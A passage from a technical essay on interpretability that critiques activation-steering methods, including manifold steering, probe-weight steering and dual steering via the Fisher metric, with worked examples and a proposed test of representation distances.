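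With many values, even the spacing between them hardly affects the correlation between path lengths. If the gaps between 91 successive ages alternated between 1 and 3 units on one curve and were all equal on the other, the two curves' path lengths would still correlate at 0.9999.

The forward steering result also follows partly from how the activation manifold is constructed. The manifold passes through every answer's average representation, and writing that average into a late layer should produce roughly that answer's average output. A manifold path between two randomly chosen ages passes through about 30 such averages, while a straight path may miss them all. A more informative test would fit the curve without Wednesday and check whether steering from Tuesday to Thursday still produces Wednesday in between.

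Besides following a different path, manifold steering changed only the chosen principal components and kept the rest of each prompt's representation, while straight-line steering replaced the whole representation. This difference probably explains little of manifold steering's advantage. The weekday and letter tasks had only 49 and 48 prompts, so their principal components should capture everything that varied between prompts, yet the advantage was about as large there as on the other tasks.

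The reverse experiment is better evidence because the search didn't use the activation manifold. But the search was confined to the 32 directions in which natural representations vary most, and the $R^2$ didn't count any movement the recovered path made outside the directions that the manifold path uses.

Finally, the steering results don't support the specific lengths that the researchers measured. For letters and ages, they numbered the averages in order and fitted the spline as a function of those numbers. Fitting a spline this way after a linear change of coordinates gives the same curve as transforming the original spline. Apart from the choice of principal components, a network rewritten in the new coordinates would therefore give the same steering results, but its path lengths could be quite different.

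### Adding a probe's weights to a representation

Many researchers steer a model by adding a multiple of a probe's weight vector $w$ to a representation $h_0$. In Euclidean distance, the closest point to $h_0$ with a target probe value $w\cdot h = c$ has the form $h_0 + tw$. Under another constant metric, with squared length $v^\top M v$, the closest point has the form $h_0 + tM^{-1}w$. Adding a multiple of $w$ therefore assumes a Euclidean metric.

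In the earlier worked example, the probe weights $(1,1)$ in one model correspond to $(0.25, 2)$ in its stretched copy. Starting from the origin, this method raises the probe's value from 0 to 2 by moving to $(1,1)$ in the first model and to $(0.12, 0.98)$ in the stretched copy. The second point corresponds to $(0.03, 1.97)$ in the first model's coordinates, so the two interventions differ. If a token has the unembedding $(1,0)$ in the first model, its logit would increase by 1 under the first intervention and by 0.03 under the second, even though the two models have identical outputs without steering.

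In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues propose dual steering, which adds $w$ to the dual coordinate $\bar u(h)$, the expected unembedding:

$$\bar u(h_t) = \bar u(h_0) + t\,w .$$

The sum makes sense in any coordinates because $\bar u$ and $w$ transform in the same way. Among all representations with $w\cdot h = c$, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original output always satisfies this equation. This is because the gradient of the divergence with respect to $h$ is $\bar u(h) - \bar u(h_0)$, by the earlier formula for KL divergence. At the minimum, moving within the plane $w \cdot h = c$ cannot reduce the divergence, so the gradient must be perpendicular to the plane and therefore a multiple of $w$.

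The smallest total change isn't necessarily the smallest unwanted change. To connect the two, Park and colleagues assume that a concept such as gender divides the vocabulary into pairs, such as "father" and "mother", and neutral tokens, such as "friend". They call the output concept-factorizable if the odds of female over male are the same in every pair. The KL divergence then splits into

$$m\cdot\text{KL}(\text{concept}) + \text{KL}(\text{everything else}),$$

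where $m$ is the original probability of all paired tokens together. If the probe's value fully determines the probability of the concept, the first term is the same everywhere on the plane, so dual steering minimises the change in everything else.

A made-up model with three tokens shows the effect. The unembeddings of "father", "mother" and "friend" are $(-1,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$. Steering starts from $h_0 = (-2,1)$ and moves along $w = (1,0)$ until "father" and "mother" are equally likely.

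| | Representation | "father" | "mother" | "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (−2, 1) | 93.6% | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| Euclidean steering | (0, 1) | 42.2% | 42.2% | 15.5% |
| Dual steering | (0, 2.33) | 47.7% | 47.7% | 4.7% |

On the way to $(2,1)$, Euclidean steering temporarily more than triples the probability of "friend", although gender is irrelevant to that word. At $(2,1)$, "friend" is back to 4.7% and "mother" has 93.6%.

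### Dual steering in Gemma and MetaCLIP

In practice, a confident model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens, and the equation for dual steering may then have no solution. Park and colleagues therefore take small steps in the direction

$$(G(h) + 0.005\,I)^{-1}w,$$

where $G(h)$ is the Fisher matrix. The added identity matrix brings a Euclidean metric back in. If the output varies in no direction that $w$ uses, the step is exactly the Euclidean one.

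The experiments tested Gemma-3-4B on changes such as verb to third person, verb to past tense and English to French, using over 300 pairs of tokens and contexts drawn from 10,000 web texts. They also tested MetaCLIP-2, a CLIP model, on changes such as yellow to green and carrot to broccoli, with the caption as the context and images in place of tokens. Steering stopped once the target concept's probability reached 0.9999.

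Park and colleagues measured side effects in three ways: the total probability of the paired tokens, the KL divergence for everything except the concept, and changes in the ranking of the alternatives. They plotted each measure as a curve against the target concept's probability, and dual steering did better than Euclidean steering on all three. In one Gemma example, Euclidean steering from "maintain" towards "maintains" shifted much of the probability to "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it directly from one verb form to the other. When they steered MetaCLIP-2 from cat to dog, Euclidean steering temporarily made a picture with both animals the top result.

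The comparison also depends on which steering vector is used. For each concept, Park and colleagues tried the difference between average representations and the difference between average dual coordinates. With the first vector, Euclidean steering often preserved the paired tokens' total probability and kept the KL divergence low, although the rankings could still shift. This is expected because adding a difference between representations doesn't require a metric, while adding a difference between dual coordinates or adding probe weights does.

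Real probes didn't fully meet the theorem's assumptions. At the same probe value, representations on the dual path usually gave the concept a lower probability than natural contexts did, so the probe's value didn't determine the concept's probability. Dual steering still had smaller side effects, but it is designed to keep the output's KL divergence small, and one of the three side-effect measures is nearly the same quantity. The experiments cover only the final layer, after which only the softmax step remains, so they can't show which distances earlier layers use.

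### A Euclidean readout with the same results

Another experiment in the manifold steering study shows why a curved path's success doesn't identify the model's metric. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a network to predict video frames of a car in a valley and recorded how its image encoder represented the car's position. A linear probe recovered the position with an $R^2$ of about 0.95. But the encoder's representations form a curve that bends back on itself, placing the left wall close to the goal on the right.

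This network doesn't output a probability for each position, so the researchers constructed one from the representation $v$:

$$P(b \mid v) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|v-\mu_b\|}{0.5}\right),$$

where $\mu_b$ is the point on the activation manifold for position $b$. This "behaviour" is a function of plain Euclidean distances. Even so, path lengths on the two manifolds correlated at 0.996, while straight-line distances between representations correlated at only 0.06 with path lengths on the behaviour manifold. A search based on the outputs also recovered the curved path. A system that uses only Euclidean distances to points on a curve can therefore produce all the signs that the study takes as evidence of a curved geometry.

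The evidence from the decoded video frames isn't circular in this way. Straight-line steering produced a blurred or ambiguously placed car, while manifold steering moved it smoothly up the hill. This is good evidence that the straight path leaves the set of representations the decoder can handle, but it doesn't show that the decoder uses distance along the curve.

### What a sharper test would measure

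A more decisive experiment would choose a distance before looking at any outputs and use it to predict how much the output changes. On the made-up circle of months, January is as far from July as from March by chord distance, but three times as far by geodesic distance. If chord distance predicts the size of the output change, moving from January to July should change the output about as much as moving from January to March. If geodesic distance predicts it, the move to July should change the output more.

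The test needs outputs spread over several answers, because a confident model's outputs are almost completely different in both cases. Wurgaft and colleagues spread the outputs by asking Llama 3.1 70B to add up to 20 days instead of up to 5. The representations still formed circles of weekdays, but the outputs became less certain.

The distance should also predict changes for features that weren't used to choose it. For instance, researchers could fit the conversion between distance and output change on months, then use it unchanged to predict the changes for weekdays and ages. They should compare chord, geodesic and whitened distances on the same pairs. Testing randomly initialised networks would show how much of the success comes from the method, and repeating the test across several training runs would show whether training regularly produces the same preferred distance. Picozzi's predictions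 of KL divergence from small steps were very accurate, but his metric is derived from the outputs, so they don't test an independently chosen distance.

Even a successful prediction wouldn't show that the model computes the distance used to make it, because two distances can rank the same pairs in the same order. Showing this requires finding the components that make the comparison, as Gurnee and colleagues did for line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku.
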